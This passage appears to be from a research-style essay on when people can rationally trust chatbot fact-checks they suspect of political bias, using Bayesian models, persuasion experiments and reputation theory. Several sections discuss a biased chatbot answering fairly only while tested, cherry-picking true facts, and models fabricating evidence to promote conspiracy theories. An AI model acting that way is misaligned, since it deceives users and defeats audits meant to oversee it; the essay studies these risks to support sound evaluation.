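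One reader of Dorst's post replied that college may attract people who are already liberal rather than make them liberal. This objection weakens predictions based on what happens to students, but it applies less to the example of abortion and guns, in which Nathan need not know which side he will join.

Dorst acknowledges another option, which is to keep the martingale rule and accept that people who break it are irrational. Thaler's results suggest that this is sometimes correct. Participants who guessed again after a message were more likely to follow it if it suited their party, so their answers shifted in a predictable direction. There was also little ambiguity in the instructions.

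### Sound updating from unreasonable beliefs

Consistent updating alone seems too weak a test of rationality. A reader who is certain that a chatbot always sides against her party can ignore every correction that hurts the party without breaking Bayes' rule, even if her certainty comes from wishful thinking. *The Distortion of Related Beliefs* (Little, 2019) models how a motive to hold one belief can distort other beliefs that support it. Someone who wants to admire a politician may decide that the newspapers criticising him are biased, and then discount their reports as much as that bias would warrant.

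Burdea and colleagues found evidence that dislike shapes beliefs about sources. They asked people how many of 100 Democrats and how many of 100 Republicans had correctly judged various factual statements. They chose statements on which the two groups had done equally well, but participants rated their own side about 9 percentage points more accurate. The best predictor of this gap was how coldly participants felt towards the other party, and there was little consistent evidence that knowing too little about its members explained it. If people were equally prejudiced against a chatbot they associated with the other party, the effect would be like setting b at 0.2, which could cut the ratio of an unwelcome correction from 19 to 4.

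Defenders of Bayesian models can reply that they use a model to explain how one belief follows from others without endorsing any of them, just as a logician can call an argument valid while rejecting its premises. Pilgrim and colleagues are similarly cautious, defining bias only as a departure from a particular model of belief updating.

The reply is correct, but it uses "rational" in a much weaker sense than the word suggests, since a consistent discount can still be a serious mistake. In the model, a reader whose b is too high is mistaken about the chatbot, so she needs better evidence about it, and a lesson in reasoning would not help her.

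Evidence can also show that a starting belief is wrong. A chatbot's error rate on a balanced set of political claims limits how high b can be, and someone who sets b far above that limit has to explain what is wrong with the test. Little and Nunnari add that motives that affect only priors do less harm in the long run, because people who keep receiving evidence will eventually agree. But Acemoglu and colleagues proved that people may not reach agreement when they are unsure what the evidence means, as they often are with a chatbot's record.

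### Arguing with an AI and learning to trust it

DiGiuseppe and Robison's warned participants argued more, but this need not have been motivated reasoning, because a Bayesian who distrusted the chatbot would also have reason to probe harder. If she trusts the chatbot, its denial lowers her probability for the claim from 0.7 to 0.11, and another question is unlikely to change her mind. If she thinks there is a 0.3 chance that the chatbot is biased (b = 0.3), the denial leaves her at 0.45, and even modest evidence could settle the question. Asking for the official attendance record might also reveal whether the chatbot is biased.

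How much people argue is therefore poor evidence of their motives, and what they argue would be better evidence. Someone who wants to find out the truth asks questions whose answers could count against her and changes her mind when the answers are good, while someone defending a belief restates it. Researchers could look for this difference in the transcripts and check whether participants also question verdicts they like.

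Arguing may still distort a person's judgement even if she had a good reason to start. Little and Nunnari's participants read information differently once they had a side to defend, though they were competing for a bonus, unlike ChatGPT's users. But thinking harder does not seem to make political bias worse in general. *Bayesian or biased?* compared people's political beliefs after they saw new evidence with those an unbiased Bayesian would hold, and found that more analytic thinkers came closer to the Bayesian answer.

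When people jointly infer whether a claim is true and whether its source is reliable, they may handle the two inferences differently. In two experiments reported in *Evidence resistance in polarized information environments*, 735 participants judged political headlines from a reliable and an unreliable source, then judged each headline again after seeing a fact-check. Their beliefs about the headlines changed in a nearly Bayesian way, though less so when the content was politically charged. Their trust in the sources responded less to the fact-checks, especially when the sources had partisan labels or a fact-check conflicted with the participants' politics.

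Some of that resistance is reasonable, since people can learn little about a source from one headline and may also doubt the fact-checker. But the pattern is worrying for AI, because a user could accept that a chatbot was right about one post after another and remain almost as suspicious of the next correction.

### Signs of a reasonable discount

Nobody can observe a motive directly, but a researcher, or the reader herself, can check for several signs that a discount is reasonable:

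- She had the suspicion before she heard the verdict, and she uses that earlier estimate of b to weigh it.
- She gives full weight to an unwelcome correction that goes against the bias she suspects.
- She would end with the same belief if she had learned who made the chatbot after reading its correction instead of before.
- She does not expect to become more suspicious whatever the chatbot answers.
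- Her suspicion falls when a reliable record shows that a correction she doubted was right.
- She can point to evidence for her estimate of b that someone who dislikes her conclusion would also accept as relevant, such as the chatbot's errors on settled claims about each party.

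## Do reasons and sources help when the speaker is distrusted?

If a chatbot gives reasons for a correction, a reader with good grounds for distrusting the chatbot can check those reasons instead of simply believing or ignoring the correction. What she finds will not depend on the chatbot's politics.

### Verdicts and checkable reasons

When a chatbot says only that a claim is false, the reader has nothing but the chatbot's credibility to go on. If the reader with the post about the senator puts b at 0.6, the denial has a likelihood ratio of only 1.6. But if the chatbot also links to the official record, and she opens it and confirms that the senator was present for 91% of last year's votes, her suspicion no longer matters, because the record is the same no matter who sent her the link.

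Reasons help a distrustful reader much less if she doesn't check them. Each one is another statement by the chatbot, so if she doubts its verdicts, she has similar grounds to doubt the facts it offers in support. The exceptions are arguments she can follow without outside help, such as a sum or a contradiction within the post. A link may also give her some reason to trust the correction even if she doesn't open it, since anyone could expose a false citation, but fewer than a third of Grok's answers to verification requests name a source.

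A reader can check whether a fact is true, but not why the chatbot chose it. This hardly matters for the senator's attendance, because a single record settles the question. But whether she padded her expenses could depend on hundreds of receipts, and a chatbot could defend her using only true statements about the legitimate ones.

### Three facts out of ten

Suppose ten facts bear on the expenses story. Seven of them count against it if it is false, and three do if it is true. The chatbot cites three facts, all against the story, and the reader confirms every one.

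If the chatbot drew its facts at random, they are strong evidence against the story. There are 120 ways to choose three facts from ten. If the story is false, 35 of them give three facts against it, and if the story is true, only one does. The likelihood ratio is 35, which would lower her belief in the story from 0.5 to 0.03.

Now suppose the chatbot searches for facts against the story and always presents three. At least three such facts exist whether the story is true or false, so it would produce such a list either way. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, even though the reader has confirmed that every fact is true.

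She usually won't know which kind of chatbot she is dealing with. The table shows how quickly the possibility of hunting weakens the same three facts as evidence.

| Probability that the chatbot hunts | Likelihood ratio | Posterior if prior is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35 | 0.03 |
| 0.05 | 5.6 | 0.15 |
| 0.1 | 3.4 | 0.23 |
| 0.3 | 1.6 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 |

If there is a 10% chance that the speaker hunted for facts favoring one side, the three checked facts have a likelihood ratio of 3.4. A bare verdict with a 10% chance of bias has a higher ratio, 6.6. A one-sided list is also evidence of hunting, since a random draw would produce one only 29% of the time even if the story were false. After seeing the list, the reader should raise her estimate of the chance of hunting from 10% to 43%.

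If the story were true, only three facts would count against it, so a fourth would prove it false, even if the chatbot had searched only for facts against the story. The reader can therefore ask for a fourth. If a chatbot that does all it can to refute the story can't find one, she should conclude that the story is true.

### Relying on an interested party

*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1985) examines when a decision maker can rely on verifiable information from people who want to influence her. She may need only one interested party if she is strategically sophisticated and knows both the relevant variables and what that party wants. If a hunter listed only three facts, for example, she would infer that there was no fourth. If she lacks that knowledge or sophistication, even competition between several parties does not generally protect her, although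 she needs less knowledge and sophistication when their interests are sufficiently opposed.

Chatbot users seldom know enough to be sceptical in this way. If 1,000 facts bore on the expenses story in the same proportions, 300 would count against it even if it were true. The chatbot would have to cite more than 300 to prove anything, and the reader would not know that threshold.

A balanced answer can also be cherry-picked. In the model of *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (2022), a sender does best by claiming a possibly exaggerated conclusion and disclosing the mix of evidence that would be expected if it were true. With 1,000 facts to choose from, a chatbot could cite seven against the story and three for it, the mix a fair sample would have if the story were false. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) mentions a related model, by Dziuda, in which the sender admits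 unfavourable facts to seem honest.

Experiments suggest that people don't allow enough for what they haven't been shown. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), participants played a simple game in which senders could reveal or withhold information. Senders revealed favourable information and withheld the rest, and many receivers were not sceptical enough about what was withheld unless they got repeated feedback. *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) came closer to the ten-facts example by letting senders pick verifiable evidence from a larger pool, and its results confirmed the theory's main qualitative predictions.

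### Facts in conversations about conspiracy theories

People who believe in conspiracy theories are a hard test for corrections, because influential theories in psychology hold that such beliefs meet psychological needs and therefore resist evidence. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had 2,190 believers discuss their theory with GPT-4 Turbo, which offered evidence tailored to each person. Belief fell by about 20%, and the effect was still there two months later. Nieman Lab's *An AI chatbot helped Americans who believe in conspiracy theories* (2024) quotes the remark, "It still works even for people who strongly distrust AI."

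In *Just the facts*, the same three researchers then tested eight versions of the conversation on 1,297 people to find out what made it persuasive. The conversation worked when participants knew that the AI aimed to change their minds, when they had to debate it, and when the AI supplied information without otherwise trying to persuade. It failed only when the researchers told the AI to persuade without presenting counterevidence.

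So the facts were essential, and a persuasive manner could not replace them. But these results don't show that participants checked any of the facts. Many probably took them on trust, believing the AI's individual claims even though they might not have trusted its conclusion.

### Does it matter who seems to be speaking?

If only checkable content persuades people, the same words should persuade them equally well whoever they think wrote them. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) told some of their 955 participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to an expert. GPT-4o wrote every reply. Participants' confidence fell by about 10 points out of 100 for conspiracy theories and 5 points for other poorly supported beliefs, with no significant difference between the two labels. In the expert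 group, 45% later described their partner in words that clearly meant a human, and 21% suspected an AI.

Boissin and colleagues conclude that the AI's persuasive power comes from its facts and evidence, not from attitudes towards AI. But we would expect the same result if participants trusted an AI and an unnamed expert about equally. To show that the speaker doesn't matter, an experiment would need a speaker participants distrust.

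In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) recruited people with negative attitudes to the COVID-19 vaccine, of whom 554 remained after exclusions. Claude Sonnet 4 argued with two groups about a COVID-19 conspiracy theory, while a control group chatted with it about the fire service. Compared with the control group, confidence in the theory fell by 7.9 points among people who knew they were talking to an AI and by 13.8 points among those who believed they were talking to a student, a journalist or a trainee social worker.

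The AI label thus reduced the conversation's effect by about 43%, and participants rated the labelled AI as less neutral. That looks like ordinary discounting, although they rated it only after it had argued with them. The researchers had also excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, which may have left the comparison group more trusting and widened the gap.

Labelling a short political message as AI-written seems to have little effect on how persuasive it is. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans a message by GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They attributed the message to an expert AI model, a human policy expert, or nobody. Support for the policies rose by 9.7 points on average. Nearly everyone in the AI group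 believed the label, but it made no significant difference to how much they changed their minds or how accurate they thought the message was.

Two features of the study limit what it implies for distrusted AIs. Gallegos and colleagues deliberately chose policies that were not very polarised, so participants had no obvious reason to suspect the AI of taking a side. The margin of error also does not rule out that the AI label reduced persuasion by 2.9 points relative to the human label, or about 30% of the average effect. That reduction would be as large as the one DiGiuseppe and Robison report after the stronger partisan warning about ChatGPT, which also led people to rate the chatbot as less persuasive.

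### An equally good case for the other side

In the conspiracy experiments described so far, the AI always argued against poorly supported beliefs. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, also had it argue for them. Their 3,996 American participants each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then talked to an AI instructed to argue for or against it. The researchers allowed the AI to invent evidence in every experiment except the one with a rule requiring it to be truthful.

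In the table, belief runs from 0 to 100. A claim counts as false if an AI fact-checker rated it below 40 out of 100 for accuracy.

| Model | Change in belief when arguing for the theory | Change in belief when arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
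| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

Most of the models were about as good at spreading a conspiracy theory as at correcting one. Participants could not easily tell that something was wrong, since they rated GPT-4o without safeguards as about equally unbiased whether it argued for or against the theory.

If an AI argues equally well for truths and falsehoods, a user who distrusts it shouldn't conclude that it is probably right just because she can't answer its arguments. She was as likely to be persuaded if the correction was wrong as if it was right, so her being persuaded has a likelihood ratio of 1 and is no evidence for the correction. Any facts she has checked are still evidence, though their strength depends on whether the chatbot picked them to support its claim.

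A very large change of mind may be slightly better evidence that the AI argued for the truth. GPT-4o without safeguards moved 16% of participants by at least 40 points when it argued against the theory, and 7% when it argued for it. Since 91% of the theories across the first three experiments were false, arguing against them nearly always meant arguing for the truth. If an AI took sides at random, a shift that large would be about 2.3 times (16/7) as likely to follow an argument against the theory as one for it.

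The rule requiring accurate arguments made GPT-4o much less effective at promoting the theories, but about as effective as before at arguing against them. The drop was partly because GPT-4o then declined to argue for the theory in 14.8% of conversations. When it did argue for one, it still had 64% of the effect that the standard model had without the rule. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues call this paltering, or misleading people with true statements. The hunting chatbot did the same with its three facts about the senator's expenses.

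Unlike the other models, GPT-5.2 usually argued against conspiracy theories even when told to promote them. It tried to promote them in only 21% of conversations, and belief in them fell by 14 points. If a model will argue only for what the evidence supports, being persuaded by it is a reason to think it is right. But someone who distrusts a chatbot's makers doubts that it is limited in this way, and she can't find out from the conversation alone.

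### Why persuasive power calls for caution

The most effective way for an AI to persuade people is to supply many facts. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 models argue for political positions with 76,977 British adults. Models told to concentrate on facts and evidence were 27% more persuasive than models told only to be as persuasive as they could.

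The extra facts were often wrong. When one version of GPT-4o was instructed to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers also estimated that if someone combined the most persuasive models and methods, the AI would make about 22 checkable claims per conversation and nearly 30% of them would be inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. Telling a model to fabricate information did not make it more persuasive, so the errors seem to be a by-product of making more claims.

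The number of claims also explains much of AI's persuasive advantage over people. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI systems made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and beat elite competitive debaters. When held to human speed and message length, the AI made about 12 claims and only tied with debaters who had trained against it. Listeners were barely more likely to think their partner had lied when more of the claims were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05). This fits the experiments with slanted fact-checking bots, whose wrong verdicts moved people about as much as their right ones.

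The ten-facts example shows why arguments should carry less weight when the speaker is skilled at finding them. Suppose an advocate looks only for facts against the expenses story and finds each one that exists with probability 0.5. He will find at least three in 77% of cases if the story is false but in only 12.5% if it is true, so this result is 6.2 times as likely if the story is false. If he finds each fact with probability 0.9, the ratio drops to 1.4. The less skilled advocate's success is stronger evidence because he would often have failed if the story were true, whereas a very capable AI would rarely fail either way.

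### When to check and when to dismiss

Suppose the reader is deciding whether to repost the claim about the senator's attendance. She thinks reposting a false claim and not reposting a true one would be equally bad, and she knows the official record would settle the question. If she doesn't check it, she will act on whichever answer seems more likely. Checking is worthwhile if the effort is less than the probability that this answer is wrong multiplied by the harm from a mistake.

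| Reader | Belief in the post after the denial | Chance that the likelier answer is wrong | Check if a mistake would cost more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior 0.7, trusts the chatbot (b = 0) | 0.11 | 0.11 | 9 times the check |
| Prior 0.7, suspects it (b = 0.6) | 0.60 | 0.40 | 2.5 times the check |
| Prior 0.99, suspects it (b = 0.6) | 0.98 | 0.02 | 64 times the check |

Of the two readers with a prior of 0.7, the suspicious one has more to gain from opening the record, so suspicion is often a better reason to check a correction than to dismiss it. She can reasonably dismiss it without checking if she was already almost certain of the claim, or if the claim matters too little to justify five minutes' work. Neither applies to a parent deciding about a vaccine, because the harm from a mistake could far outweigh the effort of an evening's reading.

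The calculation assumes that one check settles the question, which may not be true after a long conversation. Checking 37 claims at two minutes each would take over an hour, and the reader would still not know what the chatbot had left out.

She can save time by checking a few claims at random. If 30% of them are false, a sample of five has a 0.83 probability of including at least one false claim. If only 6% are false, the probability is 0.27. A sample with no false claims is therefore some evidence that the speaker isn't inventing many facts, but it doesn't show whether the speaker chose the facts selectively.

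The rest of her time is better spent looking for omissions. She can search for the strongest evidence on the other side, or ask the chatbot for it. A second conversation can undo much of the effect of a misleading one. After GPT-4o without safeguards had argued for a conspiracy theory, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues had another copy of GPT-4o rebut the false claims. Participants' belief in the theory fell by 19 points, to about 6 points below where it had started. They had just learned that the first AI might have misled them, so a second conversation without that warning might have less effect.

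## How could an AI earn weight with people who distrust its makers?

A reader who checked every correction would hardly need the chatbot. If its maker wants sceptics to believe corrections they don't check, it has to lower their b, the probability they give to the chatbot being biased on the claim at hand. To do that, the maker has to show them something that a biased chatbot would be unlikely to produce. A promise to be fair isn't enough, because the maker of a biased chatbot would promise the same.

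### A record on questions where bias would show

A sceptic might put b at 0.6 and think of bias as a lasting trait. She expects a fair chatbot to be right 95% of the time. She expects a biased one to be just as accurate except when the truth hurts its side, when it would be right only half the time. She then looks up how the chatbot answered questions that both parties now regard as settled and where the truth hurt its side, such as whether a politician it supposedly favours missed a vote.

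Each right answer is 0.95 / 0.5 = 1.9 times as probable from a fair chatbot as from a biased one. Her odds of bias start at 0.6 to 0.4, or 1.5, and six right answers in a row reduce them to

1.5 ÷ 1.9<sup>6</sup> = 0.032,

which is a probability of about 0.03. Before she saw the record, the chatbot's denial of the post about the senator would have had a likelihood ratio of about 3 for her and lowered her belief from 0.70 to 0.44. Now it has a ratio of about 15 and lowers her belief to 0.14.

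However, a wrong answer to one of these questions is ten times as likely from a biased chatbot as from a fair one, so it outweighs three right ones. Even a fair chatbot has a 26% chance of making at least one mistake in six questions.

The choice of questions matters more than their number. She expects both kinds of chatbot to be right 95% of the time on chemistry, or on truths that suit the favoured side. Each right answer therefore has a ratio of 1, and a thousand of them would leave b at 0.6. A high score on a science exam is evidence that a chatbot is accurate, but it gives her no evidence about political bias.

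### Good behaviour during a test

The calculation assumes that a biased chatbot shows its bias when people test it. But its maker may know which questions testers tend to ask, or may have it answer accurately until a slanted answer is worth the risk. The table shows how many correct answers in a row would lower b from 0.6 to below 0.05 if a biased chatbot answered some of the test questions as a fair one would.

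| Share of test questions on which a biased chatbot acts fairly | How often it is right on the test | Right answers in a row needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 6 |
| 50% | 72.5% | 13 |
| 80% | 86% | 34 |
| 95% | 92.75% | 140 |
| 100% | 95% | No number is enough |

Even a fair chatbot would answer 34 questions in a row correctly only 17% of the time. If the sceptic allows for its occasional mistakes, she would typically need to ask about 80 questions in the 80% case.

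Economists have studied this problem since *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985), which models someone deciding whether to trust a source whose motives are uncertain. A source becomes credible by being consistently accurate, so even a dishonest source has a reason to be accurate until it can gain more by exploiting its reputation. *Reputation Pays* (Salonen and Wiberg, 1987) gives a five-round example. In each round, a board hires either a safe candidate, worth 0.5 to it, or a talented one, worth 1 if he follows the board's preferred policy and 0 if he doesn't. The board thinks there is a one-in-three chance that the talented candidate shares its aims. If he doesn't, his best plan is to follow the board's policy for three rounds, follow it with probability one half in the fourth, and drop it in the fifth.

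After three good rounds, the board still puts the chance that the candidate shares its aims at one in three. A candidate who didn't share them would have behaved just as well so far, so his record isn't evidence either way. Yet the board was right to hire him, because he did what it wanted. Likewise, while a chatbot's maker still has a reputation to protect, a sceptic can have good reason to believe the chatbot's routine corrections without ever learning whether the maker is honest. She should be most careful when a single slanted answer would benefit the maker most, such as in the last days of a close election.

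In models like Sobel's, a source typically builds trust, then destroys it by exploiting it (Bils, Judd and Smith 2024). But a source may avoid this if it can pass off its lies as honest mistakes. *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (Benabou and Laroque 1992) shows that when insiders' information is imperfect, a dishonest insider can mislead the public repeatedly without ever being fully found out. The maker of an AI that is wrong 5% of the time anyway could disguise deliberate falsehoods in the same way.

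### Would a forecasting record help?

Forecasts seem to be a good source of settled questions. If a chatbot predicts who will win a seat next month, both sides will learn whether it was right, and nobody can accuse it of having looked up the answer. In *Media Bias and Reputation*, Gentzkow and Shapiro (2005) model a news source that wants a reputation for accuracy, and find that it slants its reports less when its audience is likely to learn the truth. They therefore expect little slant in forecasts of weather, sport or share prices, and more in coverage of a foreign war or a proposed tax.

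Their evidence mostly fits. When weather forecasters gave a 20% chance of rain, it rained about 20% of the time. From 1994 to 2000, the sports editors of *The New York Times* showed no overall favouritism towards the two New York football teams in their picks. Analysts' earnings forecasts were more optimistic for firms with volatile past earnings, where errors are harder to detect.

Forecasts have the same problem for the sceptic. A good record shows that the chatbot is well informed, but she suspects it of bias, and even a biased source may forecast honestly when false forecasts would soon be exposed. If so, forecasts belong near the bottom of the table.

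A slant in political forecasts would also take a long time to detect. Suppose a chatbot gives one party's candidates a 60% chance in races that are really even. An observer would typically need the results of about 150 independent races to reach odds of 20 to 1 against the chatbot's figure. Races held on the same day tend to swing together, so the observer would need more of them.

Forecasts that take longer to check would be a better test. A chatbot that predicts, during a campaign, what a tax bill will do to the deficit in three years has a reason to favour its side and little risk of being exposed soon. But the sceptic has to wait three years for the result.

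### Corrections that hurt the favoured side

The sceptic can immediately believe a correction that goes against the suspected bias, since a biased chatbot would not have issued it. Psychologists have often found that sources are more persuasive when they take a position people expected them to oppose. Young and de-Wit cite studies by Walster, Aronson and Abrahams, by Eagly, Wood and Chaiken, and by Wallace and colleagues. A source can also lose credibility by taking the expected side. In a study by Zhang, which Young and de-Wit also cite, Republicans thought the journal *Nature* more biased after learning that it had endorsed Joe Biden in 2020.

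A maker who knows this can stage such corrections. If the reader thinks there is a 0.6 probability that the maker is biased (b = 0.6), she gives a denial of the post about the opponent's bribes its full likelihood ratio of 19. If she learns that a biased maker would have its chatbot deny one in ten such posts for show, whether or not they were true, the ratio drops to 5.5.

A cleverer maker would stage only accurate corrections, of small falsehoods its side can easily give up. Readers should believe those corrections but should not lower b because of them, since a biased chatbot would issue them as readily as a fair one. A correction is good evidence of fairness only if it hurts the favoured side, such as debunking a damaging rumour about the other party's candidate the week before the vote.

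Makers can choose which answers to advertise, but they have much less control over which posts users ask about. A sceptic should therefore give more weight to a random sample of real answers than to examples the maker picked.

### When an honest adviser avoids looking biased

A fair AI can also do harm by trying too hard to look fair. Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, gives the example of a social scientist who is not racist but has concluded that affirmative action is a poor remedy for racism. If she says so, the policy maker she advises will think she is more likely to be racist and will discount her advice on other subjects. So she may recommend affirmative action instead, even if she cares about her reputation only because she wants him to listen to her next time. The policy maker then learns nothing from her recommendation, because she would have made it whatever she believed.

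In Morris's model, an adviser sees imperfect evidence about a yes-or-no question and gives an answer, and the listener later learns the truth. A biased adviser always wants the listener to lean towards the same answer, called the suspect answer here. Suppose the evidence is right 95% of the time and the listener thinks there is a 60% chance that the adviser is biased. An honest adviser reports her evidence. A biased one gives the suspect answer whenever the evidence supports it, and half the time when it doesn't.

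| Adviser's answer | Truth | Probability of bias afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Suspect answer | Adviser was right | 0.61 |
| Suspect answer | Adviser was wrong | 0.94 |
| Other answer | Either | 0.43 |

An honest adviser loses a little trust when she gives the answer people suspect her of favoring, even when it turns out to be right, because a biased adviser would have been slightly more likely to give it. She gains trust when she gives the other answer, even if it turns out to be wrong.

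Morris proves that if future advice matters enough relative to the present decision, the adviser conveys no information. Making honest advisers care more about their reputation makes this worse. The more they avoid the suspect answer, the more giving it hurts an adviser's reputation. Eventually even biased advisers have no reason to give it, so no one's answer depends on the evidence.

If conservatives suspect a chatbot of favouring Democrats, some will trust it less when it says that a rumour hurting a Democrat is false, because a biased chatbot would say the same. This happens even if a court later confirms that the rumour is false. A maker who worries about losing their trust may prefer the chatbot to call the matter disputed or decline to answer. Everyone then loses the correction, including people who would have believed it.

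In Morris's model, suspicion can also make biased advisers more careful, and it lets listeners find out who is biased. Morris shows that these benefits can be larger or smaller than the loss of honest advice. Bluntness doesn't prove honesty. In *Careerist experts and political incorrectness*, Chen and Ishida (2015) find circumstances in which unbiased experts deliberately take an unpopular position to help their reputation.

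### Why equal quotas prove little

A maker might try to satisfy everyone by correcting both parties equally often. Suppose 200 of every 1,000 posts from Party A are false, and 100 of every 1,000 from Party B. A fair chatbot with an accuracy of 0.95 would reject 230 of A's posts and 140 of B's. The maker can close the gap in two ways:

- It can reject another 90 of B's posts. Nearly all of them will be true, and the likelihood ratio of a correction to one of B's posts falls from 19 to about 6.4.
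- It can withhold 90 corrections to A's posts. About 74 of these would have been right. The corrections that remain keep their ratio of 19, but readers see far fewer of them.

A biased chatbot could meet the quota too, by matching each important correction to one side with a trivial correction to the other. *Marginal Reputation* (2024) distinguishes a reputation for taking certain actions from a reputation for taking them in the right circumstances. It borrows Thomas Schelling's point that a threat to shoot deters people only if they also believe they won't be shot if they stop. Similarly, a correction has weight only if the chatbot would have stayed silent had the claim been true, but a quota shows only how often the chatbot corrects each side.

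Quotas also give a chatbot an incentive to be vague. Morris considers a listener who thinks bias in either direction is equally likely. If there are only two possible answers, an honest adviser can again safely tell the truth. If there are more, answers cluster in the middle. A chatbot that can choose between "true", "half true" and "false" would therefore have a reason to call too many claims half true.

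### Outside checks

Morris's pessimistic results depend on the adviser's evidence being impossible to verify. If she could prove afterwards what she had seen, concern for her reputation could keep her honest. An AI could come closer to this than most human experts if it kept a dated record of the sources it consulted for each verdict and let outsiders inspect that record. Outsiders can also check the AI system itself.

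| Check | What it could show | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Published instructions | The maker has not ordered a slant in writing | Bias from training, and whether the chatbot really uses the published text |
| Audit by people the sceptics choose | How often the chatbot errs on claims that the sceptics care about | Whether it behaves the same way outside the audit |
| Proof that everyone gets the same model | No group gets a special version, and the audited model is the one in use | Whether that model is fair, and whether it adapts its answers to the user |

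For the last check, a maker could publish a digital fingerprint of the model and its instructions, a short code that changes if anyone alters either. An inspector or tamper-resistant hardware would then have to confirm that the model and instructions in public use match that fingerprint.

The checks are more useful together. If auditors hide their questions among those of ordinary users, and everyone gets the same model, a biased chatbot has little chance to behave well only when tested. That moves the sceptic from the lower rows of the table of right answers towards the top row, where six right answers are enough.

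The sceptic may distrust the auditor as well. Suppose an honest auditor reports "no bias found" 95% of the time if the chatbot is fair and 10% of the time if it is biased. A clean report is then 9.5 times as likely if the chatbot is fair, and it lowers her b from 0.60 to 0.14. But if she thinks there is a 40% chance that the maker controls the auditor and would get a clean report whether or not the chatbot is biased, the report is only 2.1 times as likely if the chatbot is fair, and b falls only to 0.42.

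The maker could hire a second auditor to vouch for the first. If she suspects the second one just as much, and a check on an auditor is as reliable as a check on a chatbot, b falls to 0.33. An endless chain of auditors, each vouching for the one before, would lower b only to about 0.26. If she thinks the maker controls either all of them or none, the extra auditors don't help.

An auditor chosen by the sceptic's side avoids the regress, because any bias would push that auditor towards finding fault. Even if the sceptic sees a 40% chance of such a bias, a clean report regains its full likelihood ratio of 9.5. But a report of bias from the same auditor would not persuade people who trust the chatbot. For someone with the same 40% doubt, its ratio would be 2.2, compared with 18 from an auditor nobody suspects.

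Independent audits might help. Radkani and colleagues cite research in which outside observers increased people's confidence in election results by certifying that officials had followed the rules. But few people can judge whether an AI audit was thorough, whereas voters can see observers at a polling station. Sceptics could also reject a favourable report from an auditor they had chosen, so they should agree on the auditor and the questions before anyone knows the result.

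### An AI for each side

A company could avoid distrust altogether by offering each group an AI that shares its views. Many users already choose a chatbot that agrees with them when they can. In Gentzkow and Shapiro's model, sources move toward their audience's views even if the audience wants only the truth. People trust a source more when it tells them what they expected, so every source has a reason to hold back news that would surprise them.

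In the model, some sources are always right and ordinary ones are usually right. Suppose readers give a claim a probability of 0.7, and an ordinary source's evidence is right 75% of the time. Readers expect a perfect source to confirm the claim 70% of the time, but an honest ordinary source would confirm it only 60% of the time. If readers never learn the truth, an ordinary source can hide this difference by reporting a quarter of its findings against the claim as findings for it.

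This lowers the likelihood ratio of its confirmations from 3 to about 1.9. Its corrections keep their ratio of 3, but they become rarer. In the extreme case, an AI that always agreed with its user would never correct her, and its confirmations would have a ratio of 1.

Such an AI could still seem very accurate. A user who gives each claim a probability of 0.7 should expect an AI that is right 95% of the time to agree with her 68% of the time, and one that guesses at random to agree half the time. If she hasn't considered that the AI might be echoing her, ten agreements in a row will multiply her odds that it is accurate rather than guessing by about 22. She will trust it a great deal, although its answers give her no evidence about the claims.

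Gentzkow and Shapiro also show that a source with equal numbers of readers on both sides has to report honestly. A slant loses as much with one half of the audience as it gains with the other, so the chance that the truth will come out is enough to make honesty the better choice. The maker of one chatbot for everyone should therefore have better incentives than the makers of a separate chatbot for each party. But a chatbot, unlike a newspaper, can tell each user something different, and if it does, a mixed audience no longer gives its maker a reason to keep it honest.

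### The value of a known lean

A partisan AI is not necessarily useless to the other side. Sethi and Yildiz (2016), in *Communication with Unknown Perspectives*, argue that people choosing a source must weigh how much it knows against how well they understand its point of view. Someone following an election may learn more from a pollster with a familiar lean than from one with a larger sample and an unknown lean. In their model, the noise in what a listener learns from a source is

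1/expertise + 1/(expertise² × precision),

where precision measures how exactly the listener knows the source's lean. A source with an expertise of 4 and a precision of 0.1 has a noise of 0.875. A source with half the expertise and a precision of 10 has a noise of only 0.525, so it is the better choice. The size and direction of the lean don't appear in the formula, because a listener who knows the lean can subtract it.

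Readers can correct for a known lean only if the source reports a number, as a bathroom scale does, so an AI with a known lean would be more useful if it gave probabilities. Suppose an audit has shown that a chatbot's odds for claims that hurt Democrats are consistently half what the evidence supports. If it gives such a claim a probability of 0.2, or odds of 1 to 4, a reader can double the odds to 1 to 2, which is a probability of about 0.33.

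An AI that only echoes its user has a perfectly predictable lean, but its answers add no evidence. In the formula, its expertise is zero and its noise is infinite. A matched AI can inform people only if evidence still changes its answers and its lean stays the same no matter who asks.

Familiarity can also divide people. In Sethi and Yildiz's model, listeners understand a source better each time they consult it, which makes them more likely to return, and they may eventually stop consulting anyone else. Whole groups can end up listening only to their own members. But if people know one another's leanings well enough at the start, everyone eventually learns from whichever source is best informed at the time.

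Publishing each AI's measured lean at release might therefore help keep its audience mixed. Each new version would need its own measurement, because readers who know how far one model leans cannot assume that its replacement leans equally far.

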